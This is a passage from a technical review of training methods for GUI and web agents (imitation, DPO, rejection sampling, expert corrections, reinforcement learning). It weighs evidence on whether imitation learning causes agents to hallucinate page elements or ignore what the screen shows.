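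Only the recorded action counts as correct, the model never operates a live app, and the reward doesn't measure hallucination. This form of reinforcement learning therefore still trains the model to match recordings, although the model learns from its own attempted answers instead of copying written ones.

The table shows the percentage of responses that Gemini 3 Flash classed as hallucinated.

| Added training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GUI-Owl-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
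|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 54.5 | 41.3 |
| Plain imitation | 39.2 | 34.0 | 35.8 |
| Plain imitation, then reinforcement learning | 35.8 | 30.9 | 30.0 |
| Imitation with structured reasoning | 29.3 | 26.9 | 29.1 |
| Imitation with structured reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 21.3 | 21.7 |

Plain imitation lowered the rate in all three models, which counts against the simple claim that imitating recordings creates the error. The rate fell most for GUI-Owl, by about 20 percentage points, and least for UI-TARS, by 5.5. But only Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general-purpose model. The other two were already specialised for interfaces, so their results show only the effect of further training. Even Qwen2.5-VL-7B has an official prompt for operating phones, so it had probably already been trained on such tasks.

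Some of the fall in the hallucination rate may come from the prompts and training data rather than from more careful reading of the page. Jin and colleagues gave each untrained model its developer's recommended prompt, but gave the trained models a different one. Some of the training examples also came from AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, the phone datasets from which the researchers had derived their error categories. The models may have learned which actions these datasets allow and how people usually perform them. Any action outside the permitted set automatically counted as a hallucination, so learning the permitted actions would reduce the rate.

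Many errors remained after plain imitation, but the 39.2% rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is hard to interpret because the test cases were error-prone and the judge sometimes flags sound responses. If the judge flagged a fifth of sound responses, as it did in its own test, the model's true error rates would be very roughly 51% before training, 26% after plain imitation and 7% after the full procedure.

The test also took place on recorded pages, so the model never had to deal with the results of its own mistakes. The first two explanations also predict that imitation will help on such pages. The results therefore contradict the general claim that imitation makes models ignore the page, but not the narrower claim that it leaves them unprepared for unfamiliar pages.

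Hu and colleagues' experiment used pages that an agent had reached through its own errors. Successful demonstrations didn't change the recovery rate on those pages, but the rate was already so close to zero that the experiment could hardly have shown a drop.

In the HalluClear experiment, plain imitation also made two models less accurate on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests models on high-resolution screenshots of professional software. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 22.6% to 17.3% and UI-TARS from 43.8% to 39.6%, while GUI-Owl improved slightly. Jin and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting on a small dataset and to forgetting of earlier skills. During imitation, they froze the part of the model that processes images, so the losses must have come from changes in how the rest of the model used its output. A model can therefore hallucinate less on familiar phone tasks but locate elements less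 accurately elsewhere.

The type of error may also change. Before any added training, UI-TARS made fewer perception errors than Qwen2.5-VL-7B but more reasoning errors, and in particular was more likely to ignore an explicit instruction for the current step. Jin and colleagues noticed that specialised agents usually acted as though such an instruction weren't there, rather than arguing against it. They suggest that specialised training may make a model overconfident or make it forget how to follow instructions.

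This is the part of their evidence closest to Lai and colleagues' diagnosis, because the agent had the relevant information and acted without using it. But ignoring an instruction is a different error from ignoring the page or history. UI-TARS and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also differ in more than their exposure to recordings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of imitation. UI-TARS still had a lower overall rate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 41.3% against 57.5%. In Lee and Choi's comparison, a specialised agent repeated its last action far less often than two general-purpose models, so that comparison also provides no evidence that specialisation makes agents worse overall.

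### Instruction tuning is also imitation

Defenders of the original diagnosis can reasonably reply that the models described here as untrained have already learned by imitation, from dialogues instead of websites. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training it on examples of requests and good answers. This step, called instruction tuning, raises the probability of the recorded answer in the same way that training on demonstrations raises the probability of the recorded click.

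Research on text suggests that instruction fine-tuning can weaken a model's use of its input. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three instruction datasets and found that all of them had few examples whose answers depend on text supplied in the request. Most requests are more like "What is the capital of France?" than a question about an attached document. The paper's hypothesis is that the model therefore learns to give less weight to the supplied text. When the researchers marked the examples that did depend on that text, the trained model did better on tasks that required it to read a passage.

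*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a related result from Goyal and colleagues. If a model can already answer many of the training examples from its stored knowledge, fine-tuning makes it rely more on that knowledge and less on the text in front of it. Such examples let the model succeed by a shortcut, much as the booking recordings did.

The invented search box could arise in the same way. A model learns from its training text that shopping sites usually have a search function, and instruction tuning may have strengthened its tendency to answer from such knowledge. Imitation would then still be responsible, but at an earlier stage than the one Lai and colleagues blamed. However, the evidence for this comes from questions about written passages, and extending it to web pages is an inference.

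The reply also stretches the meaning of imitation. Even a raw language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, so if all such prediction counts as imitation, no language model exists before imitation training and the third explanation can't be tested. It is more useful to ask which stage of training introduces the fault. Researchers could test this by giving the same pages and action lists to the raw model, the instruction-tuned model and a version trained on website recordings. None of the studies discussed here made that comparison. The raw model would be the hardest to score because it might not produce properly formed actions, and researchers would have to separate those failures from actions that refer to invented page elements.

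## Is the fault in the imitation loss or in the examples?

Researchers can also look for the cause by replacing the imitation loss or improving the recordings, while keeping the other the same. The error should become rarer when they change the one at fault. Lai and colleagues blamed the nature of supervised training, so they changed the loss.

A low imitation loss doesn't guarantee a good agent. In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to imitate successful runs by larger models on workplace software. Of the several learning rates they tried, the one that gave the worst predictions of the larger models' steps also gave the most successful agent on tasks like those in the training data.

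They also read the runs of one model at three points in its training. It did best after 5,120 examples. After 10,240 and again after 15,360, it began every attempt at one task, changing the current user, by clicking element a324, which came from the prompt's example of how to write a click. It did this whatever the page contained. No other study comes closer to observing imitation training produce the neglect. But by then the model had also nearly stopped writing any reasoning and was failing almost everything, so its training had gone wrong more generally. The loss and the data were the same throughout, so the decline doesn't show which of them was responsible.

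### AutoWebGLM's remedy

Lai and colleagues trained AutoWebGLM in three stages:

1. Imitation. The model learned from simple material, such as questions about what a page element does and one-step tasks, and then from the human demonstrations of complex tasks.
2. Preference training. The model learned from pairs of right and wrong actions, using a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).
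3. Rejection sampling fine-tuning. The model attempted tasks many times and then imitated its own successful attempts.

For the preference stage, they had the model answer each step of the complex demonstrations 20 times. They kept a step if between 1 and 19 of the answers were right. If all 20 were right, the step had nothing left to teach, and if all 20 were wrong, they suspected a fault in the recording. They then paired each distinct wrong answer with the recorded one, which gave about 13,000 pairs. The standard DPO loss for such pairs is

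L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))]

where x is the model's input, y⁺ the right answer and y⁻ the wrong one. π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant β, here 0.15, controls how far the model can usefully move away from the frozen copy. (The formula printed in the AutoWebGLM paper has a misplaced bracket that leaves the last term outside the σ.)

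Take the booking form with the empty date. The right answer is to type the date, and the wrong one is to click Search. Suppose the frozen copy gives them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. At the start of the stage, the model is identical to its copy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. If training brings the two probabilities to 0.5 each, the loss becomes

−log σ(0.15 × [log(0.5/0.05) − log(0.5/0.95)]) = −log σ(0.44) = 0.50

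But the loss would also be 0.50 if both probabilities fell to 0.01, because DPO depends only on the ratio between them. The other 98% of the probability would then go to actions that appear in neither answer. Lai and colleagues found DPO unstable by itself and added the supervised loss, which rises from 0.69 to 4.6 when the probability of typing the date falls from 0.5 to 0.01.

The rule for keeping steps also affects what the model can learn. The page-blind model from the earlier example always gives Search a probability of 0.95. On a complete form, the chance that all 20 of its answers are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. On a form with an empty date, the chance that all 20 are wrong is also 36%. The rule discards both cases, so it keeps 64% of the steps for each kind of form, and Search is still the preferred answer in 95% of the pairs. The model could lower its loss on nearly all the pairs by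 raising the probability of Search everywhere.

The rule works better for a model that already reads the page some of the time. If the model answers correctly half the time when the date is empty and 99.9% of the time when the form is complete, the rule keeps nearly all the exceptions but only 2% of the ordinary steps, so exceptions make up about 73% of the pairs. This kind of preference training therefore changes the mix of examples as well as the loss, and it changes the mix least for the models that rely most on the shortcut.

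Any answer that differs from the recording can also be labeled wrong. Pressing Enter would work as well as clicking Search, but a pair that labels it wrong trains the model to avoid it.

The table shows how each addition to the training changed AutoWebGLM's results. Mind2Web and AutoWebBench, the researchers' own test, measure step success on recorded pages. MiniWoB++ (a set of small practice pages) and WebArena (a set of copied websites) measure the share of tasks the agent completes when it acts on its own.

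| Training | AutoWebBench | Mind2Web | MiniWoB++ | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public training sets only | – | 48.1 | 44.3 | – |
| With simple tasks added | 23.5 | 48.4 | 48.3 | 2.5 |
| With simple tasks and complex demonstrations added | 61.8 | 56.7 | 81.7 | 8.3 |
| Then preference training | 62.7 | 59.5 | 80.8 | 8.5 |
| Then rejection sampling fine-tuning | – | – | 89.3 | 18.2 |

Preference training (DPO) raised the scores on recorded pages by 0.9 and 2.8 points. When the agent acted for itself, one of its two scores fell by 0.9 points and the other rose by 0.2. If neglect of the page had been a major obstacle and DPO had removed most of it, we would expect a larger gain in live use. However, these scores are success rates, and Lai and colleagues published no hallucination rate from before or after DPO.

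They do give a breakdown of the finished system's errors: 44% hallucinations, 28% poor recognition of graphics, 20% misunderstandings of the task and 8% trouble with pop-ups. They don't report how many errors they counted. A category's share is also a poor measure of how common that error is, because the share can rise when other errors become rarer. But hallucinations were still the largest category after the training meant to reduce them.

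The largest gains after the initial training came from rejection sampling fine-tuning, which uses the ordinary imitation loss. For MiniWoB++, the model trained on about 15,000 of its own successful runs, or 66,000 steps. For WebArena, it tried each practice task 64 times and trained on about 240 successful runs. This extra training doubled the WebArena score, which would be unlikely if the imitation loss by itself made agents ignore the page.

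These runs came from the same environments as the tests, though the researchers wrote new task instructions for WebArena to avoid overlap. The model may therefore have improved because it learned how those sites work, or because it trained on pages its own actions had led to. To separate the two, Lai and colleagues would have had to train another copy on human demonstrations from the same sites. Choosing whole runs by their result also leaves some errors in the training data. If an agent clicks Search twice, then fills in the date and books the flight, the run counts as a success and the model learns to imitate the second click too.

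### A larger effect on the same recorded pages

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, report a much larger gain from a similar remedy. At each recorded step, their method takes four answers from the model and pairs the recorded action with the most probable wrong answer among them. It never carries out the wrong action, so the model sees no new pages. The table shows step success on Mind2Web for Qwen3.5 models of three sizes.

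| Training | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 25.6 | 28.4 | 35.2 |
| Plain imitation | 35.4 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| Imitation with rewritten copies | 42.1 | 46.1 | 52.4 |
| Rewritten copies and preference training | 52.3 | 54.5 | 64.4 |

The rewritten copies show the same decision in another form. Some change how the model has to write an action, and others insert a mistake and its correction into the history without changing the right next action. For the largest model, training on the copies added 6.8 points, and preference training added another 12.0. This appears to be good evidence against the plain imitation loss, because all three kinds of training used the same recorded decisions.

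But the method also changes how often each decision appears. Chen and Yuille skip a step only if no valid wrong answer turns up, so unlike Lai and colleagues, they keep steps where all the answers are wrong. For the page-blind model, nearly every form with an empty date would produce a pair, while only 19% of the complete forms would. Exceptions would then make up 22% of the pairs instead of 5%. This may partly explain why their gain is so much larger than AutoWebGLM's 2.8 points on the same benchmark, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

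Chen and Yuille also prove a result that makes the two losses look less different than their names suggest. Let π be the model's probabilities for the possible actions on a page, and q the demonstrator's. If the wrong answers are random samples from the model, then at the start of preference training the gradients with respect to the model's raw scores for the actions are

supervised loss: π − q

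contrastive (DPO) loss: (β/2)(π − q)

When the date field is empty, π is 0.05 for typing the date and 0.95 for Search, while q is 1 for typing the date and 0 for Search. The difference π − q is therefore −0.95 for the date and +0.95 for Search. Training moves against the gradient, so each loss raises the date's score as much as it lowers Search's. If β is 0.15, DPO's step is 0.075 times the size of the imitation loss's step.

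Like Lai and colleagues, Chen and Yuille add the supervised loss to DPO, and they use this result to show that it doesn't work against DPO. The result also weakens their own argument, a common one for preference training, that imitation never compares the right action with the model's likely mistake. Because probabilities add up to 1, raising the probability of the recorded action already lowers the others, and the most likely mistake falls furthest. The equality holds only at the start of training and for random wrong answers. Later in training, or with the most probable mistakes deliberately chosen as the wrong answers, the two losses can lead to different models.

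The 12 points may therefore come from the loss, from the emphasis on steps the model gets wrong, or from more training, since the preference rounds follow a full round of imitation. Chen and Yuille also tested dynamic fine-tuning, which reweights the supervised loss and uses no wrong answers. It brought the largest model to 55.6%, ten points above plain imitation, so changing the loss can help even without preference pairs. However, none of these scores measures whether the agent ignores the page, and all of them come from recorded pages, where the agent never sees the results of its own clicks.

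### Switches that are already on

The clearest test of changing the examples uses switches in phone settings. People usually ask for Wi-Fi to be turned on when it is off, so in ordinary recordings a request about a switch presumably almost always leads to a click. *See, Think, Act* collected 40,918 screenshots that contain a switch and paired each with two instructions. If the Wi-Fi switch is on, the agent should click it when told to "turn Wi-Fi off", but report that the task is complete, without clicking, when told to "turn Wi-Fi on".

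Suppose an agent clicks with probability c regardless of the state of the switch. It is right in a share c of the cases that call for a click and a share 1 − c of the cases that don't. If it has learned that requests about switches lead to clicks, c is close to 1, and it scores nearly 100% on one half of the test and nearly 0% on the other. Its average is 50% whatever the value of c, so the paired instructions expose a shortcut that ordinary recordings would reward. (An agent could beat 50% without looking if most of the switches were on, because "turn off" would then usually mean a click.)

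Every column in the table after the first column of numbers shows how often the agent correctly stopped when the case called for no click.

| Agent | Clicks when it should | Stops when it should | With a prompt to check the switch | Told the true state | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.9 | 58.8 | 76.9 | – | – |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 96.2 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 92.2 | – |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 98.5 | 35.8 | 55.9 | 38.1 | 96.5 |
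| UI-TARS-7B | 94.3 | 40.0 | 70.3 | 50.9 | 96.5 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 95.4 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 97.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 95.0 | 58.2 | 74.0 | 69.8 | 96.3 |

None of the agents completely ignored the switch. OS-Atlas, the most biased agent in the table, clicked in 98.5% of the cases that called for a click and 64.1% of those that didn't. For GPT-5, a leading general-purpose model of 2025, the second figure was 36.1%. These figures don't account for where the click landed. The study's main score does, and GPT-5 gets only 37% on it, largely because it hit the right switch in just 15% of the cases that called for a click. Because the main score also penalizes poor aim, it overstates how much the agents ignore the switch.

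A prompt to check the switch helped GPT-5 and several of the small agents but made almost no difference to AgentCPM-GUI or Qwen2-VL-72B. GPT-5 also clicked less often when it should have, and the rate dropped from 91.9% to 87.3%.

The researchers then stated the true state of the switch in the prompt. OS-Atlas barely improved and still clicked in 62% of the cases that called for no click, so misreading a small icon can't explain those failures. Qwen2-VL-72B stopped correctly in 92% of cases with the same information, so most of its earlier mistakes do seem to have come from misreading the switch.

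The researchers kept the imitation loss and trained the agents on 73,652 examples from the paired set, half of which required a click, together with ordinary phone recordings. In a balanced set, a model that ignores the switch has a loss of ln 2 = 0.69 nats per step, compared with 0.20 in the earlier 95-to-5 example. After training, the four small agents stopped correctly in 96% to 97% of cases and still clicked in about 95% of the cases that required it. Supervised training can therefore teach an agent to act on what the page shows, at least for one kind of element.

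The balanced examples may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers also rewrote the reasoning in the training data so that the agent first states the switch's current position, then the position the user wants, and then decides. OS-Atlas stopped correctly in 96.5% of cases with the full reasoning, 84.0% when the current position was left out, and 85.6% when the desired position was left out. Most of the improvement over the original 35.8% remained in both cases, but the researchers did not train an agent on balanced examples without any added reasoning.

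Some of the labels were also wrong. Two models labelled the switches, and a manual check of 200 found that 91% of the recorded positions were correct. An agent that read every switch perfectly would agree with about 91% of the labels, give or take four points. The trained agents agreed with 96%, so they had probably learned some of the labelling models' mistakes. About 92% of both the training and the test examples also came from a single collection of Android recordings, so the test doesn't show how well the skill carries over to other kinds of screens.

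The gains varied more on a live phone emulator. Out of 20 tasks, OS-Atlas went from 2 successes to 11 after training, and AgentCPM-GUI went from 4 to 8.5 (a task with two parts can count as half done). UI-TARS went only from 7 to 8, although its score for stopping correctly had more than doubled on the screenshots. In one run before training, OS-Atlas was asked to turn on Wi-Fi that was already on. It misread the switch as off, clicked it, and then kept switching Wi-Fi off and on until the run failed.

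### Corrections on the agent's own path

Balanced screenshots still don't show an agent what to do after its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues, who analysed how such mistakes compound, also proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, an expert states the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and the developer adds these answers to the training data and trains again with the same loss. On the booking form, the agent would click Search and get the alert, and the expert would supply "type the date" as the action to imitate.

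Expert answers are expensive, and a real website can't easily return to an earlier state. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* gets around the need for an expert by giving the agent temporary help:

1. The agent attempts desktop tasks, and another model, Gemini 3 Pro, turns its successes and failures into written advice for each task. The advice includes a plan, the important buttons and menus, common traps, and signs that the task is finished.
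2. The agent starts a task again without the advice and takes between 1 and 20 steps.
3. The same model then takes over with the advice and tries to finish from there.
4. If it succeeds, and a judge model finds no loops or lucky accidents, the steps after the takeover become training examples, without the advice.

The steps before the takeover remain in the history, but the model doesn't learn to imitate them. It therefore practises choosing good actions after a history that may contain its own mistakes. Training on the whole run, including those early steps, gave worse results.

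After several rounds, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 55.1% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld desktop test, up from 32.7%. A related model with 30 billion parameters rose from 31.9% to 58.4%. The researchers also let the original models take the first steps of 142 tasks they had failed, then had either the original or the trained model continue without advice. The original 8B model finished 18.9% of these tasks and the trained one 39.2%. For the 30B model, the figures were 18.8% and 50.3%.

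This result is better than in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where adding successful demonstrations left the recovery rate unchanged. But it reflects general ability as well as recovery. After one or two steps, an agent has often made no mistakes yet, and a model that is better at the tasks will finish more of them from there. The trained models had also learned from expert recordings and their own complete successes, so the corrections account for only part of the gain.

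The written advice raised the success rate. In the first round, the 8B model reached 45.7% when the continuations came from a model with the full advice and 39.9% when they came from one without it. The advice targeted, among other things, repeated actions that have no effect, searches for menus that don't exist, and early claims of success. All of these can be operative hallucinations, but success rates don't show which of them became rarer.

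*Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026) focuses on when to intervene. A stronger model reviews a short stretch of an agent's actions at a time and picks out the first harmful one. The program restores the website to its state before that action, the stronger model supplies a better action, and the agent continues. The reviewer is supposed to accept an unusual route if it still leads towards the goal, so pressing Enter instead of clicking Search wouldn't count as a mistake. The method collected 977 successful runs and 9,183 single-step examples, and training on them uses only the imitation loss.

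*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) applies a similar idea to programming agents. The agent works for a while, and then an expert model takes over and finishes the task. Tests can then check the expert's finished work, which they couldn't do after a single corrected step as in DAgger. But as the expert continues, more and more of the history comes from the expert, so DAgger's theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

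### Learning what a click does

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, a study led from Meta, also train the model to predict how a page will respond to an action. At each page in the expert recordings, the model proposes several actions that differ from the expert's. A program carries them out and saves the pages that follow. The model then trains on

L = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

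where s is the page, a the action and s′ the next page, written as text. After that it trains on the expert's actions with the usual imitation loss, within the same total number of training steps as the model it is compared with.

In the recordings of the booking form, the date is always filled in, but the destination starts out empty. If the model proposes clicking Search then, it gets a page with an alert that the destination is missing. To predict when this page will appear and when a list of flights will, the model has to take account of whether the destination field is empty. The shortcut "click Search" doesn't help, because the click is the same in both cases. The model still has no action to imitate on the alert page, so it learns that the alert will appear but has to work out the next step from what it has already learned.

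In a variant called self-reflection, the model compares the pages that followed the expert's action and its own, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then trains to produce the explanation and the expert's action together. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and WebArena-Lite, a subset of WebArena tasks.

| Test and model | Imitation | Next-page prediction, then imitation | Self-reflection |
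|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8 | 60.2 | 52.7 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6 | 56.2 | 62.2 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite, Llama-3.2-3B | 6.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| WebArena-Lite, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2 | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| WebArena-Lite, Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation every time. The gains on WebArena-Lite are tiny. The percentages are consistent with a set of 165 tasks, so a rise from 4.9% to 8.5% means six more tasks. The gains on WebShop are large enough to matter. Models trained with these methods also did better there with an eighth of the demonstrations than plain imitation did with all of them, so a shortage of demonstrations can't have been imitation's only problem.

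Zhang and colleagues also used the same alternative actions for DPO, with the expert's action as the better answer and the model's own as the worse one. On WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B reached 47.3% with imitation, 53.1% with DPO and 58.6% with next-page prediction. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the figures were 80.5%, 82.8% and 85.9%, respectively. This suggests that seeing what an action leads to teaches the model more than learning that the expert did something else.

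The DPO figures may be too low. Training collapsed within a few dozen steps on both tests, and the researchers report the best result from before the collapse. Chen and Yuille had similar trouble on a tool-use test when they removed their safeguards. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 72.5% without the added supervised loss, and to zero without the initial round of imitation, because the model no longer wrote valid commands. With stable training, DPO might have come closer to next-page prediction.

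The model's WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0% when it was trained on explanations it had written for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such explanations can contain invented facts. In self-reflection, the model writes its explanations after seeing what each action did, and training on these raised the score to 58.2%.

### The comparison nobody has made

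These experiments are strong evidence that the imitation loss doesn't always lead agents to ignore the page. The switch training, the corrections and the rejection sampling all kept that loss and changed what it was applied to. But the loss may still be partly at fault, because a different one might do better on the lopsided recordings developers actually have.

Researchers could use the switches to find out. They could build one training set in which 95% of the requests call for a click and another in which half do, then train copies of the same model on each, once with the imitation loss and once with DPO. Every copy would get the same number of updates and no added reasoning. If DPO on the lopsided set taught the model to stop when it should, much of the fault would lie in the imitation loss. If the model learned this only from the balanced set, much of the fault would lie in the examples.

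The comparison also needs a copy of the model trained with the imitation loss on exactly the steps that DPO selects. Otherwise a gain from DPO could come from training more on the exceptions, which developers can do more easily by repeating those steps in ordinary training.

Even a clear result would be stronger evidence of how to fix the fault than of what caused it. A model might have learned to click every switch before it was trained on phone screens, and 73,652 balanced examples could remove that habit too. To rule that out, researchers would have to test the model before the unbalanced training as well as after it.

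## Does practice in live interfaces remove the error?

With reinforcement learning in a working interface, the agent learns from the results of its own attempts, so nobody has to supply the right action. All three explanations give some reason to expect this to help. An agent that clicks Search without reading the date field can still have a low imitation loss, but in a live interface its run stalls and gets no reward. An agent whose recordings never contained an alert now triggers alerts itself and practises on the pages that follow. If the agent learned from a demonstrator who knew which cards worked, it now finds out that Confirm fails for 20 customers in 100. An invented click on a search box wastes a step even if the habit came from the base model.

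### What a reward at the end can teach

The basic update resembles imitation. In simplified form, training moves the model's parameters in the direction

E[Σₜ A · ∇ log π(aₜ | task, page, history)]

where the sum runs over the steps of one of the agent's own runs. A, the advantage, measures how much better the run went than expected. Imitation training does the same with the demonstrator's steps and with A fixed at 1.

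A common way to calculate A is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

R is the reward, here 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two of five attempts to book the flight succeed, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Every step of a successful run then gets an advantage of 1.22, and every step of a failed run gets −0.82.

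If one of the successful runs clicked Search again under the alert before typing the date, training makes that useless click more likely. Training also makes typing the date less likely if a failed run did so at once but later chose the wrong flight. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) lists delayed feedback among the reasons to use reinforcement learning, but the delay also makes it hard to tell which step was at fault.

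These accidents average out over many runs, leaving the step's own effect on the chance of success, which can be small. If the agent completes 65% of bookings when it reacts to the alert at once and 60% when it clicks Search again first, a standard statistical test would need roughly 1,500 runs of each kind to detect the gap reliably. The same noise affects training, even though training doesn't involve such a test. If the agent always recovers from the extra click, a reward based only on success does nothing to discourage it.

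A group in which every attempt has the same result gives no training signal, because every advantage is zero. The page-blind model from the earlier examples types a missing date only 5% of the time. If a wrong first click ruins the run, all five attempts fail in 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of groups. As with AutoWebGLM's preference training, the agents that rely most on the shortcut get the least correction.

### WebRL, step by step

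Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WebRL*, trained open models on the copied websites of WebArena. The models first imitated human demonstrations and then went through eight phases of practice, each with these steps:

1. A language model writes variations on tasks that the agent has failed. A second network, the critic, estimates the agent's chance of success at each new task, and the program keeps those with an estimate between 0.05 and 0.75. GPT-4o removes tasks that the sites can't support.
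2. The agent attempts the remaining tasks.
3. A judge model reads the task, the list of actions and the HTML of the last page, and decides whether the agent succeeded. Success earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
4. The critic estimates the chance of success from each page along the way, which allows different steps of a run to receive different credit.
5. Training raises or lowers the probability of each action, with a penalty for drifting too far from the policy of the previous phase.

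The training data also include successful runs from earlier phases, so that the agent doesn't lose old skills. The program picks actions from these runs whose probability under the model is neither too high nor too low.

For a step before the end of a run, the credit in step 4 is

A = ½[V(next page) − V(page)] + ½[R − V(page)]

where V is the critic's estimate. Suppose the critic gives the booking form with the alert a 0.6 chance of success. The agent clicks Search again, and the estimate falls to 0.5. If the run succeeds in the end, the click gets ½(−0.1) + ½(0.4) = 0.15, and if it fails, −0.35. Typing the date instead raises the estimate to 0.7, and that step gets 0.25 after a success and −0.25 after a failure. So the useless click can still earn credit, but less than the useful step. This works only if the critic recognises that the second click was useless. A critic that also ignored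 the alert would give both actions the same credit.

The update in step 5 minimises

L = E[(β log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) − A)²]

where s is the page and history, and π₀ is the policy from the previous phase. The loss pulls the probability of an action towards e^(A/β) times its old value. For an advantage of 0.25, that factor is 1.65 if β is 0.5 and 1.28 if β is 1. A larger β protects what the agent learned earlier, presumably including its bad habits.

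The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B did on 165 test tasks from the sites where it had practised.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None added | 4.8% |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | 20.6% |
| Then imitation of its own successes | 23.0% |
| Then DigiRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method | 30.3% |
| Then WebRL, instead of either | 42.4% |

Imitation therefore accounts for almost 16 points of the rise from 4.8% to 42.4%. Practice then doubled the result, even though the judge was right only about 80% of the time.

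Qi and colleagues also compared the kinds of failure and found that agents trained with WebRL got stuck midway much less often than agents trained by either form of imitation. Stuck agents usually repeated one action without making progress. When they had to analyse a table, models trained by imitation often kept scrolling down, an action that occurs very frequently. The shortcut explanation predicts this error, and practice made it rarer. But the comparison counts stuck runs, not actions that contradict the page or history, and an agent can also get stuck because its clicks miss their target.

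### Practice on the open web

In OpAgent, Guo and colleagues moved practice from copied websites to real ones and added a penalty for individual steps. After each action, a program goes through these checks in order and stops at the first that applies:

- The action failed to execute: penalty.
- The web address changed: no penalty.
- The click landed on a working element: no penalty.
- The screen is exactly the same as before: penalty.
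- Otherwise, a model decides whether the change on the screen was progress, and the agent gets a penalty if it wasn't.

This penalty would miss both errors from the booking site, although it looks like a remedy for repeated clicks. Search is a working button, so the second click on it passes the third check before the program compares the screens, and so does the extra click on the plus sign. The penalty mostly catches clicks on empty space, and the paper's example value is only 0.001. A judge model also scores efficiency, but only for the run as a whole.

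After practice, the judge's average score for Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 2.01 to 3.56 out of 5 on tasks from 87 websites that were not in the training set. The same judge had supplied the reward, so some of the gain could come from learning what it scores highly. On WebArena, practice raised Qwen3-VL-32B from 27.4% to 38.1%, counting a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the gain was about 8 points. The agent had practised on the test tasks, though without seeing the answers. The map site had by far the largest improvement, from 8.2% to 42.3%, so the agent may mainly have learned to use that site.

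Guo and colleagues also report 71.6% on WebArena, but that score is not evidence for reinforcement learning. It comes from a different system, in which Gemini 3 Pro plans and checks results, and a model trained by imitation carries out the actions.

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also trained an agent on live websites, using a model with only four billion parameters. The model first learned to imitate 412 successful runs by a much larger model. It then practised on about 2,200 tasks, with five attempts per group. GPT-4.1 set the reward based on the actions, the final answer and three recent screenshots. The agent made about 54,000 attempts in the main stage of training. The table gives the percentage of tasks it completed on three sets of live web tasks.

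| Training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 52.6 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| Imitation of 412 runs | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |

Yang and colleagues kept the imitation stage short because they thought too much imitation might limit what the agent could learn later. To test this, they started another copy from 1,900 imitated runs. That copy began well but soon stopped improving, and it finished below the main version, which had imitated only 412 runs. A copy with no imitation stage also did worse than the main version. On the hardest tasks, practice improved it by only 2.3 points, compared with 22.3 for the main version. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) also found, in *WebAgent-R1*, that an initial imitation stage was important.

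We would expect this result if imitation leaves habits that are hard to remove with practice. But the larger set was also less carefully selected, so either its size or its quality could explain the difference. No one measured either version's habits.

*OpenWebRL* also tested imitation of the agent's own successes in place of reinforcement learning. The success rate fell steadily to below 30%, while reinforcement learning raised it above 50%. Imitating successes never directly lowers the probability of an action that led to failure. But it doubled AutoWebGLM's score on WebArena, and in *WebGym* (2026) a very similar method raised an eight-billion-parameter agent's score from 26.2% to 42.9%. The comparison in *OpenWebRL* also left out the rule that discards uninformative groups, and that rule had made training more stable.

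Part of OpenWebRL's success comes from giving the agent better information about the results of its actions. After each action, a program compares the browser's state before and after, then adds a short message to the agent's history, for example that a click caused no visible navigation or that a field contains something other than what the agent typed. Without these messages, the agent completed 5 to 8 percentage points fewer tasks. Other agents may therefore neglect some results because they can't see them, since a screenshot doesn't always show whether a click worked.

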